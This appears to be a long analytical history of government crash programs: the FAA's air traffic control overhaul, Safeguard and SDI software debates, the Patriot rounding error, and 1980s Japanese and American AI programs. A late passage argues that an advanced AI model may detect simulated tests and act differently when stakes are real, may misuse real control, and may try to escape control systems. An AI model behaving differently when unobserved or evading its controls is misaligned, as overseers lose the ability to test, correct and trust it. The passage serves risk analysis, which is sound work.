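Nine years after its 1988 contract with IBM collapsed, the FAA began the Next Generation Air Transportation System (NextGen), an overhaul meant to move air traffic control from ground radar to satellite navigation. Reuters' *US Air Traffic Control System Overhaul Struggling* (2025) reports that by the end of 2024 the $15 billion project had delivered only about 16 percent of its expected benefits. FLYING's *NextGen Stalls Out After $36 Billion Push* lists several programs that ran years late and over budget. The FAA canceled one of them, a new voice switch for controllers' communications. GAO found that the FAA had not updated NextGen's cost estimate since 2017 and had no plan for reducing its biggest risks.

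In May 2025 the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, announced a replacement, the Brand New Air Traffic Control System (BNATCS), with a much shorter deadline of the end of 2028. This is a crash program, and its outcome is not yet known. GAO wrote that the FAA was "buying delivery speed at the risk of cost uncertainty and potential disruptions".

### What the FAA promised

Phase 1 covers communication, surveillance, weather and training systems, and the FAA plans to complete it by December 2028. The agency expects to modernize its voice radios nine years earlier than planned, according to GAO's *Air Traffic Control Systems* (2026). In phase 2 it would develop new automation systems, which track aircraft and optimize traffic. It expects phase 2 to cost about $10.2 billion, not counting buildings, but has not set start or finish dates.

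In December 2025 the FAA's *Brand New Air Traffic Control System (BNATCS) Fact Sheet* (2025) still promised a complete new system by the end of 2028, and the Department of Transportation's version listed software among the things to be replaced. The 2028 date now applies only to phase 1. The deadline has not moved, partly because it seems to cover less work, and the work without a date is the kind of software the FAA failed to deliver in the 1990s.

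Congress appropriated $12.5 billion in July 2025, including $9 billion for phase 1 systems. The FAA now estimates that phase 1 will cost about $10.6 billion. It is adding $1 billion from its current budget and still needs $574 million (Shepardson 2026, *US lacks funding to complete first phase of air traffic control reforms*, Reuters). The price of the telecommunications upgrades has risen from $4.75 billion to $5.91 billion, which accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between the $9 billion and the current estimate.

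The amount Duffy's department wants for the whole program has grown much faster. The 2025 figures come from AVweb's *What Happened?* and the fact sheet. The later figures come from Rainey (2026), *Trump Admin Requests $50 Billion Following Air Travel Fiasco*, and Rosenberg (2026), *Duffy, Facing Skeptical Lawmakers, Defends $50B Request for Air Traffic Control*.

| When | Further money sought | Total with the first $12.5 billion |
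|---|---|---|
| After July 2025 | $19 billion | $31.5 billion |
| December 2025 | About $20 billion | About $32.5 billion |
| September 2026 | $30 billion | $42.5 billion |
| November 2026 | $50.1 billion | $62.6 billion |

The totals do not all cover the same work. The latest request reportedly includes about $10 billion to renovate airport passenger terminals, which Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, told Duffy was not a safety priority. Without the terminals, the total would still be about two-thirds higher than in 2025. Senator Tammy Duckworth, a Democrat, had reached a similar figure herself, $48 billion, but objected that Duffy had requested the money in a page-and-a-half letter.

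### GAO's review of September 2026

GAO published its review on September 14, 2026. It accepted that the FAA needed to hurry and that parts of phase 1 were progressing, but found that the agency lacked a reliable cost estimate for the program and a single schedule for the work.

A lifecycle cost estimate covers a system's full cost, from development through operation. In June 2026 FAA officials gave the auditors a figure for each phase 1 program but could not supply the supporting analysis. The officials acknowledged that they had left out the government's own costs, most of the cost of operating phase 1 and all of phase 2. The $10.6 billion is therefore closer to a purchase price than to the system's full cost. Without a complete baseline, nobody can calculate the program's cost growth, whereas in the 1990s auditors could at least show how far the FAA had moved from its own estimate.

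The FAA also lacked an integrated master schedule for phase 1, which would link dependent tasks across the whole program, as a PERT network does. It had only 11,389 separate project schedules. Several projects could fall due at the same site, and generally no one arranged the work to limit disruption to controllers. Officials said they planned to fix this but could not say when.

GAO recommended that the FAA prioritize a reliable lifecycle cost estimate and a detailed master schedule for phase 1. The Transportation Department "partially concurred" with both recommendations, and GAO stood by them. Shepardson reports that the FAA told GAO the program "remains largely on plan", including more than 95 percent of specific tasks. If those tasks are the 11,389 projects, more than 500 could be off plan, and phase 1 can't finish until every necessary project does. Without a master schedule, the FAA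 can't easily tell whether the late projects would delay the phase.

GAO considers replacing the voice switches in control towers the riskiest work. The sites are large, the technology is old, and controllers will have to run the old and new switches at the same time. Much of this work remains because NextGen's voice switch was canceled.

On December 2, 2026, Duffy told a Senate hearing that he would provide a master schedule and a more detailed cost breakdown. By then the program was 19 months old, with about 25 months left before its deadline.

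### Progress and the integrator

The fastest visible progress is in wiring. By May 2026, within a year of the announcement, the FAA had replaced 2,560 of 5,170 old copper lines, about half, with fiber-optic cable. Radar is far behind. Aviation Week's *FAA Radar System Upgrade Schedule Slips Two Months* reports that the FAA had finished only 1.6 percent of the installations, and that supply problems, tariffs and damaged units have pushed completion to September 2028. If that percentage refers to the 612 radars in the fact sheet, about ten were in place. The FAA would have to install some 25 a month for two years to meet the new date, which is only three months before the end of phase 1.

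In December 2025 the Transportation Department hired Peraton as "prime integrator" on a $1.5 billion contract to coordinate the other contractors and their technologies. The contract includes penalties for unnecessary delay or poor performance. Eight months later, FAA officials were reportedly considering a smaller role for the company. *FAA Reportedly Frustrated With ATC Overhaul Contractor* (Ryan, 2026) summarizes a Politico article in which one unnamed person said that Peraton had "basically not done any work". But the same person said the FAA had hindered Peraton from working directly with FAA staff, and another said the agency kept so much control over individual projects that Peraton could not lead. The FAA said it had not penalized Peraton or sent it a formal warning, and Peraton called the criticism incorrect.

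Claims from unnamed sources in a contract dispute deserve caution, but GAO found that thousands of schedules remained unconnected months after Peraton's appointment. This suggests that the integration work was not getting done, though GAO did not assign the blame to Peraton. Lincoln Laboratory had a similar difficulty with SAGE, where it had to coordinate organizations it could not command. The penalties may also be weaker than they look, because Peraton could argue that the FAA had prevented it from doing the job. The agency's own changes protected the contractor in much the same way in 1994. The U.S.-China Commission's AGI program would also have many contractors and would face the same question of who could give them all orders.

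### The ground stop of November 13, 2026

*FAA Modernization Faces Cost and Schedule Risks* (Arch Street, 2026), a policy blog post, connects GAO's warnings with a recent "nationwide shutdown" of the entire air traffic control system. The FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* confirms that a technical problem began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on November 13, 2026, and that the agency stopped flights across the country as a precaution, so "shutdown" is a little strong.

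Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, gives the fullest account of the ground stop. The network became unstable at 17 of the FAA's 22 en route centers, and traffic did not resume until 8:15 p.m., making this the longest nationwide stop since the attacks of September 11, 2001. The FAA counted about 12,462 canceled flights but said the stop did not directly cause all of them. It found no sign of a cyberattack.

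The FAA's early findings pointed to radar equipment in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas, where the contractor L3Harris had been installing a new router. Roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds destabilized the agency's aging equipment. The network recovered once L3Harris blocked both sites.

The parties disagree about whose fault it was. L3Harris (2026) blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper to fiber on one circuit. Juniper, which made the routers where the flooding began, says its device worked as the installer configured it. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford told a House committee that the cause was a "bad installation" of a fiber-optic line. Duffy has asked his department's acting inspector general to investigate L3Harris's management of the network, including whether the company misrepresented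 facts.

Every account of the outage connects it with telecommunications modernization, and replacing copper with fiber is part of phase 1, so the failure bears directly on the program. It is weaker evidence that haste was to blame. In 2009, long before BNATCS, a technician from Harris, one of the two companies that merged to form L3Harris, misconfigured a router and delayed 820 flights. In the recent outage, two routers were incompatible, so the problem was in how the parts worked together, as with SAGE's cockpit data link. The master schedule that GAO wanted would not have revealed the incompatibility. More testing of the combined network might have, but L3Harris says it had already spent years testing and qualifying the hardware and software.

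On the other hand, Terpstra (2026), in *In its rush to upgrade air traffic control*, reports that industry experts raised concerns before the outage about the project's speed and lack of planning. The rush may also have delayed the project. After the failure, the FAA stopped installing new Juniper routers and, on more than 60 others, disabled the function that had caused the flooding. L3Harris is waiting for the manufacturer to change its software.

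### The case for hurrying

Duffy drew the opposite lesson from the ground stop. He blamed Congress for underfunding the system and raised his request from $30 billion to $50 billion within a day. "I don't have the luxury of going slow," he told senators in December.

The evidence that old equipment is dangerous is strong, and much of it comes from the program's critics. In January 2023, the system that sends notices to pilots failed, grounding flights nationwide. The FAA then assessed all 138 of its air traffic control systems and rated 51 unsustainable and another 54 potentially unsustainable, GAO reported. In spring 2025, telecommunications failures left controllers for Newark airport temporarily unable to talk to pilots or follow aircraft on radar. GAO found that under the FAA's earlier plans, replacements for the critical systems it examined were at least 6 years away and in some cases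 10 to 13, and four had no replacement project. Given that record, a slower program would leave passengers exposed to old equipment for longer. Dozens of aviation groups have urged Congress to provide at least $30 billion (Richardson 2026, *Aviation groups urge Congress to fund FAA's $30 billion request*).

Supporters can also point to finished work. Duffy's claim that the FAA has never built as much in a single year is hard to check, but the copper replacement shows that the agency can move quickly on a simple job repeated thousands of times. The agency's earlier approach also had drawbacks. GAO criticized the FAA in 2024 for taking years to set cost, schedule and performance baselines for its modernization projects, and in 2026 for starting the current work without the estimate and schedule it needed.

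The urgency here is better documented than the case for racing China to AGI, because auditors can count outages and failing equipment.

### Compared with the 1980s

Bedford told a House hearing on December 1 that he could "absolutely assure" Congress that BNATCS would not repeat NextGen (Skinner, *FAA Upgrade Called 'Absolute Failure' During Nationwide Ground Stop Hearing*). The FAA has improved on its first attempt in one important way. Most of the 1980s program depended on new software, whereas Phase 1 of BNATCS consists largely of radios, radars and cables that crews can install site by site, and the new fiber would still carry data if Congress stopped the program.

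Installing in stages means the FAA is changing a network that is in use, so the new program can cause an outage long before it is complete. IBM's unfinished software, by contrast, wasted money but did not ground any flights. The new program's managers therefore need to know which sites they are changing, in what order, and what happens if a change fails.

Some of the FAA's management choices resemble those of the 1980s, when it combined development, testing and production to save about two years. This time it shortened procurement and began installing equipment before it had a full cost estimate or a master schedule. It fixed the deadline early both times. It has again hired a company to run a large part of the work, and again there are complaints that it interferes. The hardest comparison will come in phase 2, when the FAA has to decide what its new automation software should do. The Straits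 Times' *Trump official seeks US$50 billion for air traffic control* (2026) reports that the November request includes $7.2 billion for automation, although the FAA has not said when the work will start.

The FAA may also have a weaker fallback this time. In the 1990s it could rely on its interim repairs. In November 2026 President Trump said he had told Duffy to spend "as little as you can" on the existing system until the new one was ready. Duffy explained to senators that Trump wanted a complete overhaul rather than half-measures, and agreed that safety came before speed. But if phase 1 runs late, controllers will depend for longer on equipment that the FAA already rates as unsustainable, and any skipped maintenance will make the delay more dangerous.

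## Safeguard and the Strategic Defense Initiative

The FAA can try a new radar at one site before installing it at others, but only a nuclear war could realistically test a defense against nuclear missiles. The United States nevertheless built one, Safeguard, which entered service in 1975 and closed within months. In March 1983 President Reagan proposed a far more ambitious system, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which never entered service. The dispute over SDI produced a careful argument that nobody could justifiably trust some kinds of software, however skilled the programmers.

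### What Safeguard had to do

Bell Laboratories, the research arm of AT&T, had worked on missile defense since 1957. In 1967 its latest design became Sentinel, a system to protect cities. In 1969 the government renamed the system Safeguard and reassigned the same equipment to protecting the country's Minuteman missile silos.

*SAFEGUARD Data-Processing System* (Brown, Fabisch and Rifenberg, 1975) describes how Safeguard worked. A long-range radar would detect incoming warheads, and its computer would calculate their paths and send this information to a second site. That site's radar would track the warheads more closely while its computer chose targets and guided two kinds of interceptor, the long-range Spartan and the short-range Sprint. A command center supervised both sites.

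The computers had to send the radars new commands at least every few milliseconds and finish their calculations in between. The peak load was about ten million instructions a second. One processor could execute about 1.5 million, so each site could use up to ten processors. The operating system kept a list of tasks in order of priority and gave each free processor the most urgent task whose inputs were ready.

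The real-time programs contained 735,000 instructions. About 1.4 million more lines went into tools, simulators, installation and maintenance, a balance much like SAGE's. The work took 90 months from the first Sentinel requirements to the finished system. The whole development employed several thousand people at its peak, according to *Management and Overall Approach*, Bell Laboratories' review of its own lessons.

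IBM wrote much of the software under a subcontract that involved up to about 800 people and had cost more than $130 million by October 1974. It was a cost-plus contract, like the one that later paid IBM to rewrite the FAA's software, but IBM's profit depended on performance ratings. Bell Laboratories split the work into small tasks, and its supervisors rated each one every month.

### Testing against an imaginary attack

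The engineers tested the system by dividing a site's computer in two. One part ran the battle software, while the other generated a simulated attack and fed false echoes into the radar's receiver. They began with light attacks and worked up to the heaviest one in the specification. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test every threat.

Live tests also took place at Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific, but crews fired only one or two missiles at a time at the prototype, according to *SDI* (1988), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Even these small tests revealed things that the designers' simulations had left out, such as how a missile's fuel tank breaks up on the way down. Bell Laboratories calls those data vital to the project's success. The tests also showed that the designers had prepared the software for the wrong set of equipment faults, a mistake they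 corrected within weeks.

The engineers could not run such experiments on Soviet missiles. For years they asked for measurements of Soviet warheads at the frequencies their own radars used, but they received little data for one radar and none for the other. So they extrapolated from other frequencies and built expensive simulations that they could not always check. Safeguard passed its final tests against an attack as Bell Laboratories imagined it.

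### Why a working system closed

Bell Laboratories reports that Safeguard met its specifications on schedule and at a controlled cost. This is the builder's own assessment, and the project shrank considerably along the way. *SAFEGUARD System*, a chapter of a history of the project, says that the original plan called for up to twelve sites. After arms control talks with the Soviet Union, the government built one complex in North Dakota and a command center in Colorado. Still, critics were wrong to argue that nobody could build such a system.

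Safeguard's builders had some advantages that a crash program might lack, including more than a decade of experience with earlier versions and a prototype of the missile site radar and its computer. They had no prototype of the long-range radar, and its software caused major trouble because faults in the requirements stayed hidden until the last phase. Bell Laboratories concluded that no large project should begin without the time and money for a complete prototype.

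Estimates usually put Safeguard's total cost at about $6 billion, not adjusted for inflation. The North Dakota complex became fully operational on October 1, 1975, and the House of Representatives voted the next day to shut it down. The Army began deactivating it in early 1976. Only the long-range radar stayed in use, for early warning.

Congress saw little point in paying to operate Safeguard, less because of its software than because the Soviet Union could easily overwhelm it. The treaty between the two countries allowed one site with 100 interceptors. By 1975 the Soviet Union was deploying missiles that carried six warheads each, so 17 missiles could deliver 102 warheads, more than Safeguard could have stopped even if every interceptor had hit. The few large radars were also obvious targets, and the interceptors were useless without them. Like SAGE, Safeguard fell short because of events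 outside the project, and its software was never tested in a war.

### Parnas's argument

Reagan asked scientists for a defense that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". SDI would attack missiles throughout their flight, partly from satellites, so its software would have to coordinate far more sensors and weapons than Safeguard's. The Pentagon office running SDI appointed a panel on the computing problems. One member, the software engineer David Parnas, resigned on June 28, 1985, and sent eight short essays with his letter. He did not object to weapons work and had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft.

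Parnas (1985) argues in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* that software can't be tested the way most other engineered products can. Continuous mathematics describes most bridges and engines, so a small change in the load produces a small change in the result, and engineers can test a few points and trust the range between them. A program has an enormous number of separate states, and its behavior in one may not predict its behavior in the next, but testers can't try them all. The Office of Technology Assessment repeats a calculation by the computer scientist John Shore that checking every sum on an eight-digit calculator, at one a second, would take about 1.3 billion years.

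Programmers cope by trial and error. They write a program, test it, release it when they find new faults slowly enough, and correct the rest as users run into them. Parnas's case against SDI is that the program would have lost each of these opportunities:

- The designers would not know the targets. Software that recognizes warheads needs assumptions about how warheads and decoys look and move, and the enemy could change both on the day of battle.
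- They would not know which of their own satellites, computers and communication links would survive. Engineers can build systems that tolerate failures when the failures are rare, predictable and unrelated, but an attacker would cause many at once.
- They could not test the system under realistic conditions. Even a minor change to an aircraft's software requires flight tests, and faults still appear in combat.
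- They could not repair it in use. Programmers had flown out to Navy ships by helicopter to fix software, but this war would probably be over in about an hour.

Parnas adds that the software would have to meet strict deadlines under an unpredictable load, while contractors kept changing its many parts. He concludes that the system might work, but that nobody would ever have good reason to believe it did.

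He also argued that neither better methods nor artificial intelligence would solve the problem. Better methods help, but they depend on experience with similar systems, and no similar systems existed. In 1977 he had begun to rebuild the software for a Navy aircraft with the best academic methods. The job should have taken two to four years, but it was still unfinished in 1985. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was funding AI in the same years. The AI of the time relied on rules of thumb collected from experts, and he thought nobody could tell when such a program would fail.

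Parnas also dismissed mathematical proofs of correctness, because the proofs he had seen covered programs of under 500 lines. That reason is out of date. In 2009 an Australian team proved that about 8,700 lines of an operating system kernel, seL4, met their specification, and the tools have improved a great deal since. But Parnas also objected that a proof shows only that a program matches its specification, and that the designers of SDI did not know enough about the attack to write a correct specification. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, drafted a reply, *Computing for SDI* (1985), which objects that "there is no law of computer science" against verifying even the most complex programs. That is true, but it does not answer Parnas's objection about the specification.

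### The replies

The rest of the panel, the Eastport Study Group, disagreed with Parnas. Its *Summer Study 1985* (1985) found that the software was feasible with technology that could exist within several years, provided the program changed its design. Contractors had planned the weapons and sensors first and treated the software as an accessory that would take less than 5 percent of the cost. The group called managing the battle the "paramount" problem and wanted the design to start there.

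The group proposed a looser system in which satellites would form local clusters that could fight on their own and share information when possible, without one central picture of every warhead. In its analysis, close coordination, such as preventing two weapons from firing at the same target, improved performance by only about 20 percent and caused many of the difficulties in testing. Engineers could test a few loosely connected clusters and infer how the whole system would perform.

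The panel accepted that a full-scale test was impossible, but pointed out that America's nuclear missiles could not be tested at full scale either. If a type of missile hits its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners assume that about 80 percent would hit theirs in a war, because one missile's malfunction does not usually cause another's.

The comparison assumes that the parts fail independently, which is hard to guarantee with software. Suppose a defense has 100 groups of satellites and each has an 80 percent chance of working. If they fail independently, about 80 will work, and fewer than 60 almost never will. But suppose all 100 run the same program, and there is a 20 percent chance that it contains a fault that an attack would trigger everywhere. The average is still 80 groups, but one time in five the defense stops nothing. The Office of Technology Assessment points out that replacing a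 failed program with a copy brings back the same failure. The Eastport group recommended extensive redundancy and cross-checking, which would help only if the duplicate parts did not contain the same faults.

Both sides cited the space shuttle. Parnas recalled that an unlucky sequence of events in its computers had stopped a launch despite extensive testing. The Eastport Study Group answered that errors had delayed launches but had never appeared in the critical code for ascent and descent. The shuttle's record was good, but it flew many times and its engineers could correct the software between flights, whereas SDI would, in effect, have been used only once.

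The panel also replied that the defense did not have to be perfect, because early versions only had to stop enough warheads to make Soviet planners unsure that an attack would succeed. This is a reasonable aim, but a much smaller one than Reagan's. Parnas was judging the promise to make nuclear weapons obsolete, which would require Americans to trust the system. Deterrence requires only Soviet doubt, which Polaris probably created even with defective warheads. Later writers have often blurred this distinction. Halpern (2005), in *Buggy Software and Missile Defense*, summarizes the critics as saying that missile defense needs a perfection that software cannot reach. But Parnas did not ask for perfection. He wrote elsewhere that a system should be judged by whether it works acceptably when people first use it, not by its number of errors.

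### The verdict of 1988 and the end of SDI

Congress asked the Office of Technology Assessment to judge the dispute. Parnas and Charles Seitz, a member of the Eastport group, sat on its advisory panel. The study found a "significant probability", meaning one large enough to take seriously, that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in war. It defined catastrophic failure as losing at least 90 percent of expected performance, such as stopping 1,000 warheads instead of 10,000. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work* reported that such a failure was "likely", which is stronger than the finding.

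The study gave no number because it found no sound way to calculate one. It based its judgment on the record of large software systems such as the long-distance telephone network, which had become dependable only after years of use and correction. Safeguard was little help as a model because it had defended a small area against warheads late in their flight.

SDI officials replied that the problems were manageable, and that the military had deployed Minuteman and the Navy's Aegis ship defense system without complete tests. Frederick Brooks, a leading authority on large software projects, told the Senate that he saw no reason why existing methods could not produce the software. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* also rejected the critics' claims. But a study for the program, *Strategic Defense Initiative Organization software testing initiative*, found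 that the testing technology the program expected to have would not meet the system's needs.

In *Speaking as scientists*, Rebecca Slayton, a historian of the missile defense debates, offers a reason why experts who knew the same record could disagree so completely. Physicists, she argues, treated SDI as a set of simple systems that obey fundamental laws, while computer professionals talked about complex systems and how people produce them. A physicist can calculate how much energy a laser needs to burn through a missile's skin, and an opponent can check the result. No equation gives the chance that an untested program will fail, so Parnas and Brooks had to argue from experience. Slayton developed the comparison in her book *Arguments that Count*. Computer professionals had also opposed missile defense in the late 1960s, according to R&D World's *Who Speaks for Science?*, which reports on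 one of her talks.

SDI ended before the dispute was settled. In 1990 the program adopted Brilliant Pebbles, a plan to orbit thousands of small interceptors, each with its own sensors and computer. The plan resembled the Eastport group's loosely coordinated design. In 1991, as the Soviet Union weakened, President George H. W. Bush reduced the goal to stopping a limited attack. In May 1993 the Clinton administration closed the SDI office and gave its remaining work to a new agency that concentrated on shorter-range missiles. By then the government had spent about $30 billion and improved sensors and interceptors, some of which led to later weapons, but it had not deployed a national missile defense.

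### The Patriot at Dhahran

The Army did use a much smaller missile defense system, Patriot, in combat in these years. It had designed Patriot to shoot down aircraft in Europe and to stay in one place for only a few hours. In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot had to defend fixed sites for days against Iraqi Scud missiles, which flew more than twice as fast as its original targets. On February 25, a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track a Scud, which hit an Army barracks and killed 28 Americans. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to a rounding error.

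After Patriot's radar detects an object, the computer predicts where it will be at the next pulse and searches only that area. The prediction depends on the system's clock, which counts tenths of a second in whole numbers. The computer multiplied this count by 0.1 to get seconds, but 0.1 has no exact form in binary, just as a third has none in decimals. The computer's 24-bit registers cut off the extra digits, so the stored value was too small by one part in 2²⁰, or about a millionth. The error in the computed time therefore grew with the time since the last restart. After 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, the error was 360,000 / 1,048,576 = 0.3433 seconds.

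| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the search area (meters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of operation, the target falls outside the search area. The Dhahran battery had been running for more than 100 hours, so it was searching several hundred meters away from the Scud. GAO's distances assume a speed of about 2,000 meters a second. At the 3,750 miles an hour GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 meters, which would still put the Scud far outside the search area.

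The rounding error was in code some twenty years old, and on its own it should have been harmless. Skeel points out in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* that tracking depends on the time between two pulses, so if both times are wrong by the same amount, the error cancels. But programmers adapting Patriot to faster targets had added a more accurate time conversion, and they put it in only some of the half a dozen or so places that needed it. The computer then subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, so the whole error remained.

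The Army already knew part of this from Israeli data it received on February 11, which showed a 20 percent shift after eight hours. American commanders had declined to use data recorders because they feared the devices might shut the system down. The Army released corrected software on February 16 and warned users on February 21 against "very long run times" without saying how long. Officials assumed that nobody would run a battery for so long. Restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The new software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack.

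Patriot might have missed even with a correct clock. The Army claimed a 70 percent success rate against Scuds, but GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found that the evidence did not support that figure.

The case supports Parnas in several ways. The enemy and the conditions differed from those in the specification, a change made to deal with them caused a new fault, and the evidence came from combat. Any battery running the same software for that long would have failed the same way, so a second one would have been a poor backup. However, an endurance test like the one the Army ran afterward could have revealed the fault. The testers had not expected anyone to run the system for that long.

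### How far the argument reaches AI systems

Parnas's objections apply only weakly to AI models in ordinary use. Companies can test a model in millions of trials before release, offer it to a few users first, and correct it while people are using it. People can come to trust such a model by using it, as they did with the telephone network, and most of its mistakes are small enough to allow this.

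His argument is much stronger where a model's first serious failure could be irreversible. Testers can't safely give a model real control of a weapon, a power grid or its own successors to see whether it would misuse that control, so they have to simulate the situation, as Safeguard's engineers did. Unlike a radar program, a capable model may recognize the simulation and behave differently in it, so the test may not show what the model would do when the stakes are real. A trained model also has no detailed specification, so proof is even less help than it would have been for SDI. And copies of one model share their faults, so using one copy to check another gives less protection than it seems to.

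The Eastport group's best reply does not apply well to AI either, because a missile defense that stops half the warheads is still useful, while a control system that stops half of a model's attempts to escape it may be of very little use.

Parnas's argument shows that developers could not be confident how an advanced AI system would behave in situations they had never been able to test, though the system might still work. How many such situations remain depends partly on how they release it. Gradual public release gives them many chances to find faults while the consequences are still small. In a secret state project, only staff and a few official users would be there to find faults. If the project's leaders first put the system to serious use in a crisis with China, they would be close to the conditions Parnas described in 1985.

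## State AI programs of the 1980s in the United States and Japan

When Parnas wrote in 1985 that the AI of his day could not make missile defense work, Japan and the United States already had ten-year plans to build much better AI. Japan started its Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982, and DARPA started Strategic Computing in 1983, partly in response. Neither program delivered the intelligent machines it had promised. These are the government programs closest in subject to a state-led AGI project, though they were tiny by comparison, costing about $1.4 billion together over a decade.

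### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In the 1970s, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) organized joint research that helped Japanese companies dominate the market for memory chips. MITI hoped to repeat this success with computers and to answer the charge that Japan merely copied American designs, according to *A historical perspective on developing foundations iInfo(TM) information systems* (2009). It therefore chose logic programming, an approach that researchers were developing mainly outside the United States.

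In logic programming, the programmer writes facts and rules instead of step-by-step instructions, and the computer searches for conclusions that follow from them. Given that Ann is Bob's parent, that Bob is Carol's parent, and that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can work out that Ann is Carol's grandparent. MITI's planners expected to express expert knowledge as such rules and to have many processors work through them at once.

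Japan's Fifth Generation project aimed to build a computer that could perform 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences per second, according to the reference article *Fifth Generation Computer*. A typical workstation at the time managed about 100,000. The planners allowed three years for initial research, four for building the subsystems and three for a working prototype. The government and several computer companies set up a research center, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), to do the work.

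The plan's two parts, logic programming and parallel processing, soon conflicted. Prolog, the main logic language, tries one rule and, if that leads nowhere, goes back and tries another. This backtracking is hard to combine with many processors working at once. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) recounts how Ehud Shapiro, a visiting computer scientist, designed a parallel language at ICOT that left backtracking out. The project moved toward this approach, which made the machines easier to build, but programmers then had to write the searches that Prolog did automatically.

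By 1992 ICOT and its partners had built a series of parallel computers, and a programming language and operating system for them. The project had cost ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) and employed around 100 young engineers, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993).

ICOT asked outside scientists to evaluate the results that June. Shapiro, one of the evaluators, compared the evaluation workshop to "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials who attended (Shapiro 1992). One logic programmer after another praised the project and urged the ministry to extend ICOT. Many of them had built their careers on the approach, so their praise is weak evidence that it had worked.

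The German computer scientist Bibel (1992) gave a more careful verdict in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*. By economic standards, he wrote, the project would count as a total failure, because its impact so far was "probably close to zero". He thought this was the wrong standard for basic research and expected the impact to become enormous in the long run, though 34 years later logic programming is still a specialists' tool. On scientific grounds, he praised the use of logic as a single framework for designing both machines and software, and the speed gained from parallel processing.

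*Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009), which is critical of ICOT's approach, reports that Japanese firms refused to turn the institute's machines into products. The most likely reason is that ordinary computers were improving too fast. Suppose a specialized machine takes five years to design and build, and is ten times faster than the ordinary computers available when design begins. If ordinary processors double in speed every 18 months, they will be about as fast as the specialized machine by the time it is finished. They are also cheaper because they sell in huge numbers, and they run existing software.

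### The plan for Strategic Computing

The fullest history of the American program is *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman 2002). DARPA commissioned the book but withdrew its support before the historians had finished. A new office director feared that a favorable history would look like a whitewash and that critics would use an unfavorable one against the agency. The historians continued independently but never got complete access to DARPA's records.

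Robert Kahn and Robert Cooper, who shaped DARPA's Strategic Computing program, disagreed about how research works. Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to fund better chips, then new kinds of computer, then AI software, and let useful applications emerge. Cooper, DARPA's director, had to win support for the program from the Pentagon and Congress, so he insisted on military products with target dates. The plan published in October 1983 contained both ideas. A pyramid diagram showed the technologies resting on one another, and a set of timelines ran to 1993. Cooper's view dominated the text, in which applications would "pull" the research forward by requiring more than existing technology could do.

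The plan named one application for each of the three services. The Autonomous Land Vehicle for the Army would drive itself cross-country on reconnaissance missions. The Pilot's Associate for the Air Force would advise a fighter pilot on navigation, tactics and the condition of the aircraft. A battle management system for the Navy would assess the enemy and propose plans.

DARPA's planners worked backward from each application to the computing it would need. The vehicle was supposed to cover 50 kilometers at up to 60 kilometers an hour. They estimated that this would require an expert system, a program that applies rules collected from human specialists, with about 6,500 rules and a speed of 7,000 rules a second. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. The vehicle's vision software would need a computer at least 250 times faster than those available and small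 enough to fit on board.

The dates had a weaker basis. Kahn asked experts to predict what their fields could achieve in five or ten years with enough money. Clinton Kelly, who ran the vehicle project, thought the vision researchers' estimates were too cautious and recalled that he "sort of added twenty percent". The researchers objected, and he agreed to a compromise they still thought was too hard.

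According to a July 1983 draft, success would depend on "technological breakthroughs". Roland and Shiman point out that nobody can schedule a breakthrough, so the managers of the applications could not know when the new technology would arrive or what it would look like. They had to design around existing technology, so their projects could not drive the research forward. In *Three Anecdotes from the DARPA Autonomous Land Vehicle Project*, Dan Shapiro recalls being asked at the last minute to improve a 300-page proposal for the vehicle. It moved smoothly from the problem to the company's abilities and its management plan, but never mentioned a technical approach.

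### Results against the targets

| Part of the program | Target for about 1993 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Land Vehicle | 50 km across country at up to 60 km/h | Averaged 14 km/h on a road in 1987; canceled in 1988 |
| Pilot's Associate | Expert advice to a pilot in real time | Prototypes; no operational use in the 1990s |
| Naval battle management | Assess forces, propose and explain plans | In routine use at Pacific Fleet headquarters by 1987 |
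| Speech recognition | 10,000 words of continuous speech from any speaker | Achieved |
| Vision | Reconnaissance in a changing environment | Goal dropped by 1987 |
| Expert systems | General-purpose software applying 12,000 rules a second | Custom systems only |

The vehicle project's contracts came in the wrong order. Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, won the main contract in August 1984, but the researchers who were to supply its vision software did not begin signing theirs until January 1985, and some signed well into 1986. DARPA added an early demonstration in May 1985, so the company bought standard parts and used a simple method to find the edges of a road. The vehicle covered 1,016 meters in 1,060 seconds, slower than walking pace.

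DARPA's Autonomous Land Vehicle had to go faster every few months. Shadows, tracked dirt and a low autumn sun made the road hard to detect with its cameras. One road-finding method worked only on flat ground, and another worked on hills but not on curves. The engineers had no time for general solutions, so they chose whatever would pass the next demonstration, and the university researchers could rarely get time on the vehicle to test their ideas. In November 1987 the vehicle beat its required average speed by four kilometers an hour and steered around plastic trash cans. The next day a panel visited the site, and one member, Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon University, called the program "too much demo-driven". DARPA dropped the milestones and canceled the project the following April.

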